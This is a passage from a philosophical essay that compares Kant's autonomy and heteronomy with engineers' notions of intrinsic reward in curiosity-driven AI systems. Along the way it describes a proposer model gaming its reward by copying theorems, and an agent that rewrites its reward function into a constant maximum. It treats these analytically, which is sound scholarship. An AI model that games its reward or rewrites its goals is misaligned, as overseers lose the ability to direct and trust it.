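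*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) applies a similar approach to robots in a system called RATS. A language model generates tasks using the objects in a scene, and a curiosity reward favours tasks that are new and that the robot would complete about half the time. RATS stores successful behaviours in a library of skills.

### Measuring progress again

Two recent systems come closer to the older idea of learning progress. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to act in Little-Zoo, a text-based world where it can pick up objects, grow plants and use them to raise animals. They gave it 25,000 goals, of which 80 per cent were impossible. For example, it could not grow a lion in a scene without water, because the lion's prey needed plants and the plants needed water. Only 0.1 per cent of the goals involved growing carnivores.

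Testing the agent on every goal again and again would have taken far too long. MAGELLAN instead trains a second version of the same language model to estimate $C(g)$, the agent's chance of achieving goal $g$. It keeps earlier versions of this estimator and compares the latest with an older one:

$$\text{progress}(g) = \lvert C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g) \rvert$$

Impossible and mastered goals both score zero because the agent's estimated chance of success stays near 0 for the former and near 1 for the latter. The formula ignores whether the estimate rises or falls, so a goal also scores highly when the agent is forgetting how to achieve it. If its estimated chance of growing a plant fell from 0.95 to 0.75, that goal would score 0.20 and the agent would practise it more. The estimator works on the meaning of the goals, so practice on one kind of plant also changes its estimates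 for others.

The agent mostly selects goals in proportion to these scores, but it selects at least one in five at random. After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90 per cent success in every category without using the researchers' groupings of goals. A method that used those groupings learned faster, mainly because all the impossible goals were in one group that it could easily set aside. Gaven and colleagues used a very small model in a tightly controlled world, and they caution against assuming that the result will hold elsewhere.

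*CompassPlay* (2026) returns to the setting of Absolute Zero and asks how much a proposed problem would teach the solver. The most direct way to find out is to train a copy of the solver on some problems and measure its improvement. A slightly earlier system called SOAR does this, but it needs many extra training runs. CompassPlay predicts the improvement instead. Training on any problem pushes the solver's parameters in some direction, which a calculation called the gradient gives. CompassPlay computes this direction $g$ for the proposed problem and the direction $g_{\text{ref}}$ for a set of reference problems, and rewards the proposer for their agreement:

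$$r_{\text{propose}} = \cos(g,\, g_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. When they agree, a small training step on the new problem should reduce the solver's error on the reference problems. Like Oudeyer's reward, this one is based on earlier error minus later error, but CompassPlay predicts the later error and uses reference problems that the designers chose. In the coding experiments, these were 32 mathematics problems with known solutions.

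Compared with Absolute Zero's reward, CompassPlay raised average accuracy by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 points on mathematics. The coding result is firmer because CompassPlay's mathematics scores varied by about 2.7 points between runs. The same experiments cast further doubt on rewarding difficulty, because training the proposer with Absolute Zero's reward gave 47.7 per cent on mathematics, while the one run that trained only the solver gave 48.0 per cent.

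In a second set of experiments, the solver had to prove theorems. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to suggest a new one. The solver's proof of the old theorem served as the reference, so the proposer could best match it by copying. After 75 rounds, 96 per cent of the proposals that qualified for the reward were close copies of the theorem the proposer had seen, many with only the names changed. The designers then multiplied the reward by a measure of how different the new theorem was from the old one, which suppressed the copying.

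### Where the reward is computed and when it acts

Researchers wrote the reward formula in each of these systems, or in MAGELLAN's case the formula for choosing goals, and none of the agents can revise it. The systems differ more in where the calculation takes place and whether it continues after deployment.

| System | Where the calculation takes place | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | In the agent's reward generator | During training |
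| Oudeyer and colleagues | In the robot's record of its own errors | Whenever the robot chooses an action |
| Zhao and colleagues | In the training program, from the solver's attempts and a Python interpreter's checks | During training |
| Gaven and colleagues | In a second version of the agent's language model | During training, to choose goals |
| *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* | In the part of the system that selects tasks | During play, though the stored skills remain in use |
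| *Skill Self-Play* | In the training program, from hidden tests of the solver's answers | During training |
| *CompassPlay* | In the training program, from the solver's parameters and the reference problems | During training |
| *Explorer-Zero* | In the training program, from eight attempts by a fixed solver | During training |

Even a reward that depends on the model's own abilities may need something outside the model to check the answers. Absolute Zero uses the Python interpreter for this, and CompassPlay's theorem experiments use the proof-checking program Lean. Some researchers are trying to do without such a check. The August 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes G-Zero, a system whose reward measures how much a hint the model writes for itself changes the solver's predictions.

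Most of these systems use the reward only during training. If someone gives the trained Absolute Zero model a problem, the model works on it without calculating how much it might learn. Training has made it better at solving problems, and perhaps at proposing them, but no part of it measures or pursues its own improvement while it is being used.

Oudeyer's robot is different because its designers did not separate learning from use. At each step it lists the actions it could take, estimates how much progress each would bring, and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. If an engineer deleted this calculation, the robot could only choose actions at random, as it already does occasionally.

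## Two meanings of inside: Kant's and the engineer's

Oudeyer's robot works out its reward from its own record of errors, and nobody tells it which toy to try next. It seems natural to say that its motivation comes from inside. But "inside" could mean four things here:

1. The machine computes the drive within its own body.
2. The drive does not serve an assigned task.
3. The agent can change the drive at will.
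4. The will issues the principle as a law.

Engineers use "inside" in the first three senses, and Kant uses it in the fourth. A drive can be inside in all three of the engineers' senses without being inside in Kant's.

### Internal and intrinsic

In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, which is based on their *What is intrinsic motivation?* (2007), Oudeyer and Kaplan object that roboticists often treat "intrinsic" as a synonym for "internal". A motivation is internal if the organism produces the reward, and external if the reward comes from elsewhere, such as a parent. Whether the motivation is intrinsic depends on the kind of reward, not its source.

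They illustrate this with a child who does his homework thoroughly. If he does it to escape punishment, his motivation is external and extrinsic. If he does it because he thinks it will help him get the job he dreams of, his motivation is internal, since the ambition is his own, but still extrinsic, since the homework is a means to something else. If he does it because he enjoys discovering new things, his motivation is both internal and intrinsic. Kant would put all three cases in one class, since in each the child adopts his principle because of something he wants.

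Doing something "for its own sake" is hard to program, so Oudeyer and Kaplan use a more exact definition of intrinsic motivation, drawn from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. On their account, an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever that information means. A robot that seeks surprise compares what it expected with what it observed, using the same calculation for sounds as for colours, whereas a robot that seeks energy has to treat one particular number as its energy level. Hunger and thirst are therefore internal but not intrinsic motivations. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* similarly describes extrinsic motivation as assuming that an expert or a need supervises the learning.

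A reward can be free of any task in this sense and still exist because of one. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, placed a simulated agent in a grid of 36 squares with two boxes. When there was food, each closed box contained some, but it escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. The researchers measured the agent's fitness by counting its meals. The agent learned from a separate reward function, and a computer searched 54,000 candidates for the one that led to the highest fitness.

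In one version of the experiment, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so it could not gain fitness during that time. The best reward function penalised a hungry agent less when a box was half open (−0.01) than at other times (−0.05). The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were empty, and was ready when the food arrived. Singh and colleagues think evolution probably made exploration and play enjoyable for animals in much the same way.

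By Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, this reward is not intrinsic, because it depends on what a particular signal means, namely that a box is half open. Singh and colleagues call the behavior intrinsically motivated because it looks like play and brings no immediate benefit. Either way, what the drive rewards in this experiment is different from why the agent has it. The agent had this reward only because the reward led to fitness, but it did not open boxes in order to be fit.

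Some computer scientists define autonomy by where goals come from. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) quote Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, who say that autonomous agents have goals "generated from within rather than adopted from other agents". These goals arise from motivations, which Luck and d'Inverno describe as underived components that characterise the agent's nature. Kant could accept this as a description of the first student. But according to his further-law argument, when a principle comes from the subject's nature, the will does not give that principle to itself. Luck and d'Inverno's definition of autonomy is therefore close to Kant's explanation of heteronomy.

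### Pressure from within

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the psychologists who developed self-determination theory, also connect intrinsic motivation with autonomy. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) call intrinsically motivated behavior "the prototype of self-determination". *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) gives play, exploration and curiosity as typical examples of it.

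Ryan and Deci do not think every motive inside a person is autonomous, though. People sometimes work to keep up their self-esteem or to avoid guilt and shame. Ryan and Deci call this introjection and describe it as "internally controlled", since the person supplies the rewards and punishments herself. In *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, Deci and Ryan (1987) even use Kant's word, contrasting autonomous with heteronomous regulation. One of their examples is a person with anorexia who intentionally abstains from food but experiences it as a compulsion.

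Deci and Ryan therefore agree with Kant that an internal motive can be heteronomous, but they use a different test. They count behavior as autonomous to the degree that the whole self endorses it and the person experiences it as her own. Someone who finishes a tedious chapter because she would be ashamed to abandon a book fails both tests, since she is pressuring herself and her principle depends on wanting to avoid shame. The first student feels no such pressure, so Deci and Ryan consider her a model of autonomy, although she is heteronomous on Kant's view.

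The second student reads because she thinks she ought to develop her abilities. Self-determination theory would class her motivation as *extrinsic* because she acts on the value of reading and not on her enjoyment of it, though the motivation could still be autonomous in the theory's sense if she fully endorses that value. Kant counts her as autonomous because of her reason for holding her principle, whether or not she feels wholehearted about it.

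Ryan and Deci cite hundreds of studies to support the view that more autonomous motivation improves students' engagement, learning and wellness. These studies are good evidence of which motives help people to flourish, but they cannot show whether a principle is fit to be a law. Kant could therefore be right about the first student's principle even if Ryan and Deci are right that she is in the healthiest possible state for learning. Their test is also hard to apply to a curiosity-driven machine, because nothing in a reward formula represents whether the agent endorses the reward.

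### The textbook's boundary

The standard theory of reinforcement learning places the reward outside the agent. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their widely used textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) define the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. Their general rule is that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it. A robot's motors and sensors usually belong to the environment, and so do an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs.

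The same rule applies to rewards. A robot may compute its reward inside its own body, but Sutton and Barto always treat that computation as external to the agent "because it defines the task facing the agent", and the agent must not be able to change its task at will.

One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. The learning agent receives a battery reading of high or low and decides whether to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, if the battery is low, go back and recharge. It receives a reward for each can and a penalty of 3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The agent can influence the battery level by recharging, but it can't make the reading high just by choosing to, or decide that a flat battery carries no penalty. Both the reading and the penalty are therefore outside the agent, even if the robot carries the equipment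 that computes them.

Sutton and Barto write that this boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, "not of its knowledge". An agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, just as someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. Likewise, on Kant's view, the curious student could learn from a psychologist exactly why proofs delight her, and her delight would still not be part of her will.

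Singh and colleagues divide an animal's environment in two. The external environment is the world around the animal. The internal environment consists of systems within the animal but outside its learning system, and these produce its rewards. Since all rewards are therefore internal, they conclude that dividing rewards into internal and external is not useful. Their account makes the comparison with Kant even closer, because he similarly places inclinations within the person but outside her will.

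However, an engineer may move the boundary to suit the problem. Sutton and Barto point out that one robot can contain several agents, and that a high-level agent's decisions may be part of the situation a lower-level agent faces. They ask whether a driver's actions are muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the turning of the tyres or choices of destination, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between an agent's actions and its observations can shift as the agent's control and understanding grow.

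Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that even whether something is an agent depends on the chosen frame of reference. The frame must specify the system's boundary, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behavior count as adaptation. For example, one could describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees as having the goal of doing so. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, and Abel and colleagues hold that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

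Some frames can be better than others, even though a frame is needed. Abel and colleagues mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat a system as having goals when that helps explain and predict it. If one description predicts a system much better than another, that is a reason to prefer it, so the choice is not arbitrary.

Kant's boundary is also harder to move than the engineer's, because it matters to the person making a decision and not only to an observer. The student can discover that she is curious, but she has to decide whether to read on. She can't redraw the line between discovering and deciding to suit the problem, as an engineer can with a robot's motors.

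### Five cases

The four senses give different results for five things that might direct a machine.

| Case | Computed in the machine's body | Free of an assigned task or need | Under the agent's control | Issued by the will as law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-battery signal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Curiosity bonus | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Operator's command | No | No | No | No |
| Goal the agent samples for itself | Yes | Yes, if the sampling rule is | The goal is, but the sampling rule is not | No |
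| Reward function the agent has rewritten | Yes | Depends on what guides the rewriting | The function is, but what guides the rewriting may not be | Not through rewriting alone |

Only something with a will can be heteronomous, so a machine with a "no" in the last column is not necessarily heteronomous.

The low-battery signal and the operator's command differ only in where they come from. That difference matters to someone repairing the robot, but Kant put internal and external grounds in the same table of heteronomy. Unlike the low-battery signal, the curiosity bonus is not tied to a fixed need, which makes it a better guide for open-ended learning. But the agent did not write the formula for the bonus and cannot alter it. The entry in the first column also assumes that the machine itself calculates the bonus, which it does not do in Absolute Zero.

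Researchers gave MAGELLAN's agent both its goals and the rule for choosing among them, although the sampled goal looks more like the agent's own choice. The agent decides, for instance, whether to practise growing a plant or raising an animal. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) makes a similar point about an earlier design in which agents set their own agenda of goals. He observes that a given ordering of preferences determines which goals those agents choose, so the goals are only subordinate ones. A student who picks algebra over geometry because she expects to enjoy it more is in a comparable position, since she did not choose the taste that led her to pick it.

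### Control and law

Both the textbook and Kant place drives outside the agent, but the textbook does so because the agent cannot change them, and Kant because they cannot supply a law. To test whether this difference matters, suppose the student had a dial that set how much she enjoyed algebra. By the textbook's rule, her enjoyment would now fall inside the agent, since she could change it at will. Kant would ask why she chose that setting. If she turned the dial up because a night of algebra would then be more pleasant than anything else she could do, pleasure would still be her ground for reading. The dial would give her more material principles to choose from without giving her a formal one.

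The moral law is the opposite case. Nobody can change it by deciding to, and Kant's villain acknowledges its authority even while he breaks it. The textbook's rule would therefore place the moral law outside the agent, along with the battery and the motors, but for Kant it is the one principle that comes from the will itself. Control over a principle is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for giving oneself a law.

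Something a person cannot alter can still count as coming from her will. The woman with the restaurant bill can't change the rules of addition, yet they do not interfere with her calculation from outside. Hooker and Kim use a similar example against the idea that autonomy means independence. In their example, a child who answers that two and two make five, and boasts that this is his autonomous choice, has misunderstood autonomy.

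They infer that ethics constrains an autonomous agent from within. On their account, behavior is an action only if the agent's reasons can explain it, and reasons can explain it only if they are coherent. They hold that ethical principles are simply the conditions under which reasons are coherent. They conclude that truly autonomous actions cannot be unethical and that unethical behavior is not really action.

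That conclusion is too strong. When a man lies to get a loan, his reason explains the lie, since he wants the money and expects the bank to believe him. He could not will that everyone in his position lie, but he has still acted. If he had not acted, nobody could hold him responsible for lying, which is the difficulty Sidgwick raised for Kant. The arithmetic example supports only the weaker claim that a requirement can be beyond an agent's control without being an outside influence on the agent.

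Engineers have a practical reason to care about control, because an agent that could set its own score could award itself the maximum at every step and learn nothing useful. Hooker and Kim quote Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's remark, in their textbook on artificial intelligence, that an agent judged by its own opinion of its performance could achieve perfect rationality by "deluding itself". Kant faces a related problem, because a law that a person could repeal whenever she liked would hardly bind her. Sutton and Barto prevent the agent from changing the standard by placing it outside the agent, whereas Kant places it in the will but denies that the will can choose its content.

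### An agent that revises its final goal

An agent that can rewrite its own reward function breaks the textbook's rule, so it is the hardest case for anyone who wants to treat drives as outside the agent. Totschnig thinks such an agent could be autonomous in the full philosophical sense. He complains that engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance, even if its goal is fixed. Citing G 4:440–441, he defines full autonomy as the capacity to decide by oneself what one's goal or principle of action will be. One of his examples is an agent that decides by itself to devote its efforts to gaining knowledge.

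This example could describe the first student, who decided by herself to devote her nights to learning. Kant would call her principle heteronomous by the definition he gives in the passage Totschnig cites. Her deciding by herself doesn't establish why she adopted the goal, and for Kant that reason determines whether her will gave itself the law.

Many writers on the long-term future of AI deny that a rational agent would ever revise its final goal. Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument and finds it in the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others:

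1. A rational agent judges every possible action by its current final goal.
2. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it.
3. The agent will therefore never choose to change it.

Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make paper clips. It becomes far more intelligent than any human but keeps this goal and eventually turns the whole universe into paper clips.

Totschnig replies that an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world, because the agent has to interpret the goal and its interpretation may change as it learns. Once an agent making paper clips has used up all the paper and all the people who might use the clips, it is no longer clear that a bent piece of wire is a paper clip. More precise wording wouldn't remove the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. An instruction to collect phlogiston,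 the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would puzzle us just as much today.

This is a good objection to the idea that designers can fix a goal's meaning for ever, but a weaker argument for full autonomy, although Totschnig says that such reinterpretation amounts to full autonomy for practical purposes. A man who wants to be healthy may learn that his favourite exercise is ruining his knees and take up swimming. His idea of what health requires has changed, and he may live quite differently, but he still acts because he wants to be healthy. In the same way, an agent that revises its idea of a paper clip has not acquired a new ground for making paper clips.

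Totschnig considers his second argument decisive. He says a general intelligence would understand what goals are and would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals that appeared valid to it. He claims it would change its original goal whether values came from the objective world or from the agent's own reason, evolution or subjective will.

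The argument assumes that an agent will stop pursuing a goal if it sees no justification for it. Some people sometimes do, but others keep chasing promotions they no longer see any point in. Totschnig says we can be "sure" that a general AI won't pursue just any goal we give it. To be sure of that, we would have to know that recognising a reason is enough to move an agent, which a follower of Hume would deny.

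Even if the agent did change its goal, it would give itself the law in Kant's sense only if the new principle came from its own faculty of reason. Kant would not call the other three outcomes autonomous. An agent that took its values from its evolution would be following a law that nature gave it, like the student who goes by what human beings happen to enjoy. An agent that took them from its subjective will would be going by whatever it happened to want. An agent that found them in the objective world would still be taking its law from outside its will.

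### What guides the rewriting

Suppose an agent receives a reward for learning progress and may replace its reward function once. It compares three options by estimating the total reward over the next 1,000 steps.

| Option | Total by the present function | Total by the function it would then have |
|---|---|---|
| Keep rewarding learning progress | 40 | 40 |
| Reward each paper clip made | 5 | 300 |
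| Give a reward of 1 at every step | 0 | 1,000 |

If the agent scores these futures by its present reward function, it will keep that function, as the finality argument predicts. If it scores each future by the function it would then have, it will choose the constant reward, after which every action earns the same reward. The agent has complete control over its reward function in both cases, but its choice depends on a rule for comparing futures that it has not written. If it can rewrite that rule as well, it needs some way of choosing among rules, and the same question applies to that.

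Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig, discusses an arrangement of this kind. An agent might make paper clips because they serve humanity, then switch to making something else when it judges that there are enough of them. Its working goal changes, but the goal at the root of the hierarchy stays fixed. Dennis expects that Totschnig would deny such an agent full autonomy, but doubts that this is obviously right, since many people would call such a flexible agent fully autonomous. That is an ordinary use of the word, but by Kant's test we cannot infer the ground of an agent's end from its flexibility about means, as his learned steward demonstrates.

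Dennis also rejects the finality argument as a prediction. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so one that would never knowingly change its goal might still do so by mistake. Limited time and memory may also lead agents to use methods other than picking the action with the highest expected score, and some of those methods could allow a deliberate change of goal. A mistaken change would free the agent from its earlier drive, but it wouldn't make the agent self-governing, because the agent wouldn't have chosen its new goal.

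An agent could also have a good reason, by the standard of its current goal, to change that goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, point out that an agent might rewrite its goals to cooperate, bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. If others could inspect its goals and see that it now cared about keeping its word, they might accept a deal they would otherwise have refused. Step 2 of the finality argument is therefore not always true. But this agent changes its goal to serve what it already wanted, so its principle for rewriting is hypothetical. The earlier drive still determines the change, even though the agent may no longer have that drive afterwards.

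Critics might generalise this into an argument against every agent that rewrites its own reward function. They could say that some earlier drive, which came from designers or a training process, led the agent to make any such change. This causal claim is probably true, but the second student's sense of duty also has a history, and that history does not settle the ground on which she now holds her principle. Similarly, a search for fitness explains why the agent with the boxes had its reward function, but the agent was not learning to increase fitness. An earlier drive could likewise help to produce a way of judging goals that no longer referred to that drive.

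Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, denies that machines can get this far. Wright says they may have competing incentives but cannot freely choose which one to make their reason for acting, because they always follow whichever best satisfies their performance measures in the way their programming specifies. This is true of the agent with the three options, but it would not be true of an agent that rejected the highest-scoring reward function because it could not will that function's principle as a law for every rational being. Such an agent would also need a reason to follow that test other than a higher score for passing it.

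## Whether a curiosity-driven agent can be heteronomous at all

An agent that always picks the highest-scoring reward function does not give itself a law, but that alone does not make it heteronomous, since the same is true of a falling stone. To be heteronomous in the way the student is, the agent must have a will that adopts a principle because of some object the agent wants. Kant's later works explain what adopting a principle involves.

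### Taking an inclination into a maxim

In the *Religion* (6:23–24), Kant writes that an incentive can determine a person's will only if he has incorporated it into his maxim, that is, made it a general rule for his conduct. The Kant scholar Henry Allison called this the Incorporation Thesis. At ten to two the student badly wants to start the next section. According to the thesis, she reads on because she counts this wish as a good enough reason under her policy of reading whatever interests her, and the wish alone, however strong, does not make her read on.

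Kant needs the thesis to hold people responsible. He argues at 6:21 that moral evil can lie only in a rule that the will makes for the use of its freedom, not in a natural impulse or in an object that determines the will through inclination. If an impulse were the ultimate ground of a man's theft, we could trace the theft entirely to natural causes and could not blame him for it. The thesis also applies to good conduct, since the moral law is itself an incentive that a person has to make her maxim.

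*Kant's Incorporation Requirement* (McCarty 2008) quotes the philosopher Rüdiger Bittner's quip that an incentive that cannot determine the will until the agent incorporates it cannot determine the will at all. Bittner is right that the inclination itself does not then determine the will. But it can still be the person's reason for acting, much as evidence can be a jury's reason for convicting someone even though the jury must first accept it.

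Moral weakness is a harder case. Kant describes people who sincerely adopt the moral law and then fail to follow it, citing the Apostle Paul's lament that he wills the good but does not do it. If Paul's maxim is good, an inclination seems to have moved him without entering his maxim. Allison replies that the weak person deceives himself, calling a free choice a weakness to escape responsibility. McCarty objects that Paul calls himself wretched and is not making excuses.

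McCarty thinks most interpreters misunderstand incorporation. He compares a maxim to the major premise in practical reasoning, as did the ethics textbook Kant taught from. The student's premise might be that finding things out is good. She adds that the next section would let her find something out, and concludes that reading it would be good.

On either reading, heteronomy requires a principle. Suppose the student has firmly decided to stop but absent-mindedly turns the page. If she does not act on any principle in turning it, her will has not adopted any law, so it has not taken its law from an object. People may do many things this way, in which case fewer of their actions are heteronomous than Kant's readers usually suppose.

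### Appetite without interest

Animals also act on desires. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:211), Kant defines life as a being's capacity to act in accordance with its ideas, so a dog that smells a rabbit and runs after it is using a faculty of desire. But at 6:213 he says that impulse determines an animal's choice and only affects a human being's. The student may feel her curiosity as strongly as the dog wants the rabbit, but she still has to decide whether to follow it.

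In the note at G 4:459–460, Kant says that only rational beings take an interest in things, while beings without reason merely have appetites. His later definition of interest (6:212) helps to explain why. A person has an interest when her understanding judges that a pleasure and a desire are connected by a general rule, even if the rule holds only for her. The student, for example, thinks of algebra as worth staying up for. A dog may enjoy every chase, but on Kant's view it cannot make it a rule to chase rabbits for enjoyment.

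Curiosity does not require this ability. A rat will explore a maze that has no food in it. In the *Religion* (6:26), Kant describes a "mechanical self-love" that does not require the faculty of reason and includes the drives for self-preservation, reproduction and company. He does not mention exploration, but a rat seems to need reason no more for exploring than for seeking company. Its curiosity therefore doesn't make it heteronomous in the way the student is. Nor does curiosity make an artificial agent heteronomous in that way if the agent explores only as a rat does.

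### Sidgwick's objection

This contrast between people and animals depends on people freely choosing what they do from inclination, which Henry Sidgwick thought Kant had failed to establish. If natural impulses produce whatever people do from inclination, people choose those actions no more freely than a rat chooses to explore. In *The Kantian Conception of Free Will*, Sidgwick traces the difficulty to two meanings of "freedom".

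By *rational freedom* he means the freedom that a person has in proportion as she acts on reason. By *neutral freedom* he means the power to choose between good and evil, which she exercises just as much when she chooses evil. Kant relies on neutral freedom when he discusses blame, for example when he says that a thief could have refrained from stealing. But he relies on rational freedom when he says that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same. Sidgwick does not object to the idea of rational freedom. He observes that we often call people slaves of their passions, whereas nobody was ever called a slave of reason. But he thinks that Kant cannot use one word for both ideas:

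1. If freedom is rational freedom, the thief was not free when he stole, and we cannot hold him responsible.
2. If freedom is neutral freedom, the thief freely chose his bad life, and it expresses who he is as fully as a saint's life expresses who the saint is.
3. As events in time, the saint's actions have natural causes just as the thief's do.
4. So if freedom is neutral, Kant cannot say that the thief has let nature rule him while the saint has realised his true self.

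Sidgwick concludes that if Kant's followers keep neutral freedom, they will have to abandon or profoundly modify what Kant says about heteronomy.

The difficulty was already familiar in Kant's lifetime. *How Compatibilists Can Account for the Moral Motive* reports that Karl Leonhard Reinhold, an early follower of Kant, held that immoral conduct could not be imputed to pure reason. Leonhard Creuzer agreed and concluded, fatalistically, that immoral actions happen when natural forces intervene and outweigh the force of the person's intelligible ground, the non-natural source of her actions.

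Defenders of Kant usually reply with his distinction between the will and the power of choice (6:226). Laws come from the will, which in this narrower sense is practical reason itself, and maxims come from choice. Kant says that only choice is free, and that the lawgiving will is neither free nor unfree because it does not relate directly to actions. So a person can freely choose a maxim that conflicts with the law her own reason gives her. Similarly, she might write herself a training schedule on Sunday and decide on Tuesday to skip the run, and both would be her own doing.

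It is doubtful that the distinction solves the problem. In the same passage, Kant refuses to define freedom as the ability to choose for or against the law, and he calls the possibility of departing from the law an incapacity. *On a Supposed Solution to the Reinhold/Sidgwick Problem* denies that the *Metaphysics of Morals* contains a solution. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *freedom of the will and the highest good* finds a better account of wrongdoing in the *Religion*, where a wrongdoer knows what morality demands and decides to exempt himself. It adds that this account is compatible with the second *Critique*'s argument for freedom but not with the *Groundwork*'s.

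The distinction at least lets Kant consistently hold the thief responsible, even if Kant cannot explain how a free being comes to choose against its own reason. It also changes the idea of heteronomy much as Sidgwick expected. A heteronomous person has freely adopted a principle grounded in something she wants, rather than being overpowered by nature.

On Creuzer's view, an artificial agent could easily be in the same condition as a person who does wrong, since natural forces produce the behavior of both, but a stone would be in that condition too. On the reply that makes the student responsible for her maxim, heteronomy requires a power of choice, which an artificial agent may not have.

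### Three verdicts

Franz, in *Kant and the Designation of AI as Autonomous or Heteronomous*, the abstract of a conference paper, considers three possible views of present AI systems. Applied to an agent that an intrinsic reward drives, they are:

1. The agent is heteronomous, because an object sets its principle.
2. The agent is not even heteronomous, because it has no maxims.
3. The agent is heteronomous only in a derivative sense, as a tool of beings that set ends.

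Franz first says that AI systems are heteronomous because they operate only by hypothetical imperatives. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar argument. They argue that programmers write a machine's rules to please its users, so something external, the users' happiness, determines the machine's "will".

This does not describe a curiosity bonus very well. An agent whose reward is its own prediction error does not aim at anyone's happiness, so it does not show the self-love that Kant found in material principles, which is a concern for one's *own* happiness. A defender of the verdict that the agent is heteronomous would do better to say that its object is novelty or learning progress, and that it depends on this object just as the student depends on her enjoyment. The bonus may then be internal in all the engineers' senses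 and still not be a law that a will has issued.

But the argument also treats a conditional instruction as a hypothetical imperative. A hypothetical imperative presupposes a willed end. A thermostat's program may contain the line "If the room is below 18 degrees, turn on the heating," but the thermostat has not willed a warm room. Nor does conditional wording make an imperative hypothetical. "If you have made a promise, keep it" is conditional, but it doesn't depend on anything the promiser wants. Manna and Nath are therefore mistaken when they infer that a categorical imperative would become hypothetical if a programmer encoded it as a command for achieving a set of goals. The kind of imperative depends on why the agent follows the command, and an agent that merely executes it has no reason of its own for doing so.

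Manna and Nath claim that AI systems have heteronomous wills, but they also argue that these systems have no faculty of choice, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Franz doubts that AI systems should be called heteronomous, because they don't seem to choose freely between hypothetical and categorical imperatives.

Manna and Nath argue that a machine lacks choice because it is a deterministic system that cannot go beyond its programming. But the same reasoning would deny choice to humans, since Kant thinks that human conduct, considered as a series of events in nature, is as predictable as an eclipse. If natural causes do not by themselves exclude choice in humans, they do not exclude it in machines either.

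Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023) give a different answer in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?* They are replying to Thomas Powers, who suggested that a machine might make a good Kantian agent because it would never suffer from weakness of will. They object that Kant's moral agent must face a conflict between inclination and law and choose the law. They argue that a machine that faces no such conflict has no will and so cannot be autonomous. If they are right, it cannot have a heteronomous will either.

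Conflict between motives is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a will. Kant says a holy will, such as God's, always agrees with the moral law and needs no imperatives, but it is still a will. And a machine can have conflicting drives. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.6 for collecting a coin and 0.5 for entering an unfamiliar corridor, and has time for only one. If it has learned to maximise the total reward, it will take the coin. The two rewards favour different actions, but the agent doesn't have to decide whether to maximise the total.

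Chakraborty and Bhuyan are more convincing when they say that a machine cannot make a universal law out of a personal maxim, because this concerns whether it has any maxims. Hooker and Kim offer a useful test, which is whether we can reasonably explain a behavior by reasons that the agent has. They say that a hiccup is not an action, because nobody hiccups for a reason, but that someone who holds her breath to stop the hiccups is acting, although her behavior has neurological causes too. If a driver avoids a bridge because of a bad memory but has no reason for avoiding it, Hooker and Kim count the memory only as a cause. They think the output of a robot's neural network is likewise a cause of what the robot does and not a reason for it.

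By this test, an agent that learned to explore a maze from its prediction errors is not heteronomous. Its network takes in an image and produces a left turn. The agent has no reason of its own to turn left, such as to see something new, though describing it as having that reason may help us predict what it does.

Franz suggests that the best solution may be to call AI systems heteronomous in a derivative sense. They set no ends themselves and are tools, in a sense that goes back to Aristotle, of beings that do. Words often apply derivatively, as when we call a diet healthy because it keeps people healthy.

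The comparison works less well for heteronomy. Suppose one researcher trains a curious agent because she wants to be famous, and another trains an identical agent because she thinks she has a duty to help cure a disease. If a tool inherits its status from its user's principle, only the first researcher's agent is heteronomous, and the second's is derivatively autonomous. Franz might say instead that every tool is heteronomous because someone else directs it, but that would make a hammer heteronomous too.

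The idea of a tool is more helpful for deciding who is responsible. At 6:223 Kant defines a person as someone whose actions can be imputed to her, and a thing as something to which nothing can be imputed. If a curiosity-driven agent is a thing, we must hold people responsible for the harm it causes, and Chakraborty and Bhuyan hold its designers and programmers responsible. But this follows from the agent having no will of its own, so we don't need to call it heteronomous.

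### Reward and pleasure

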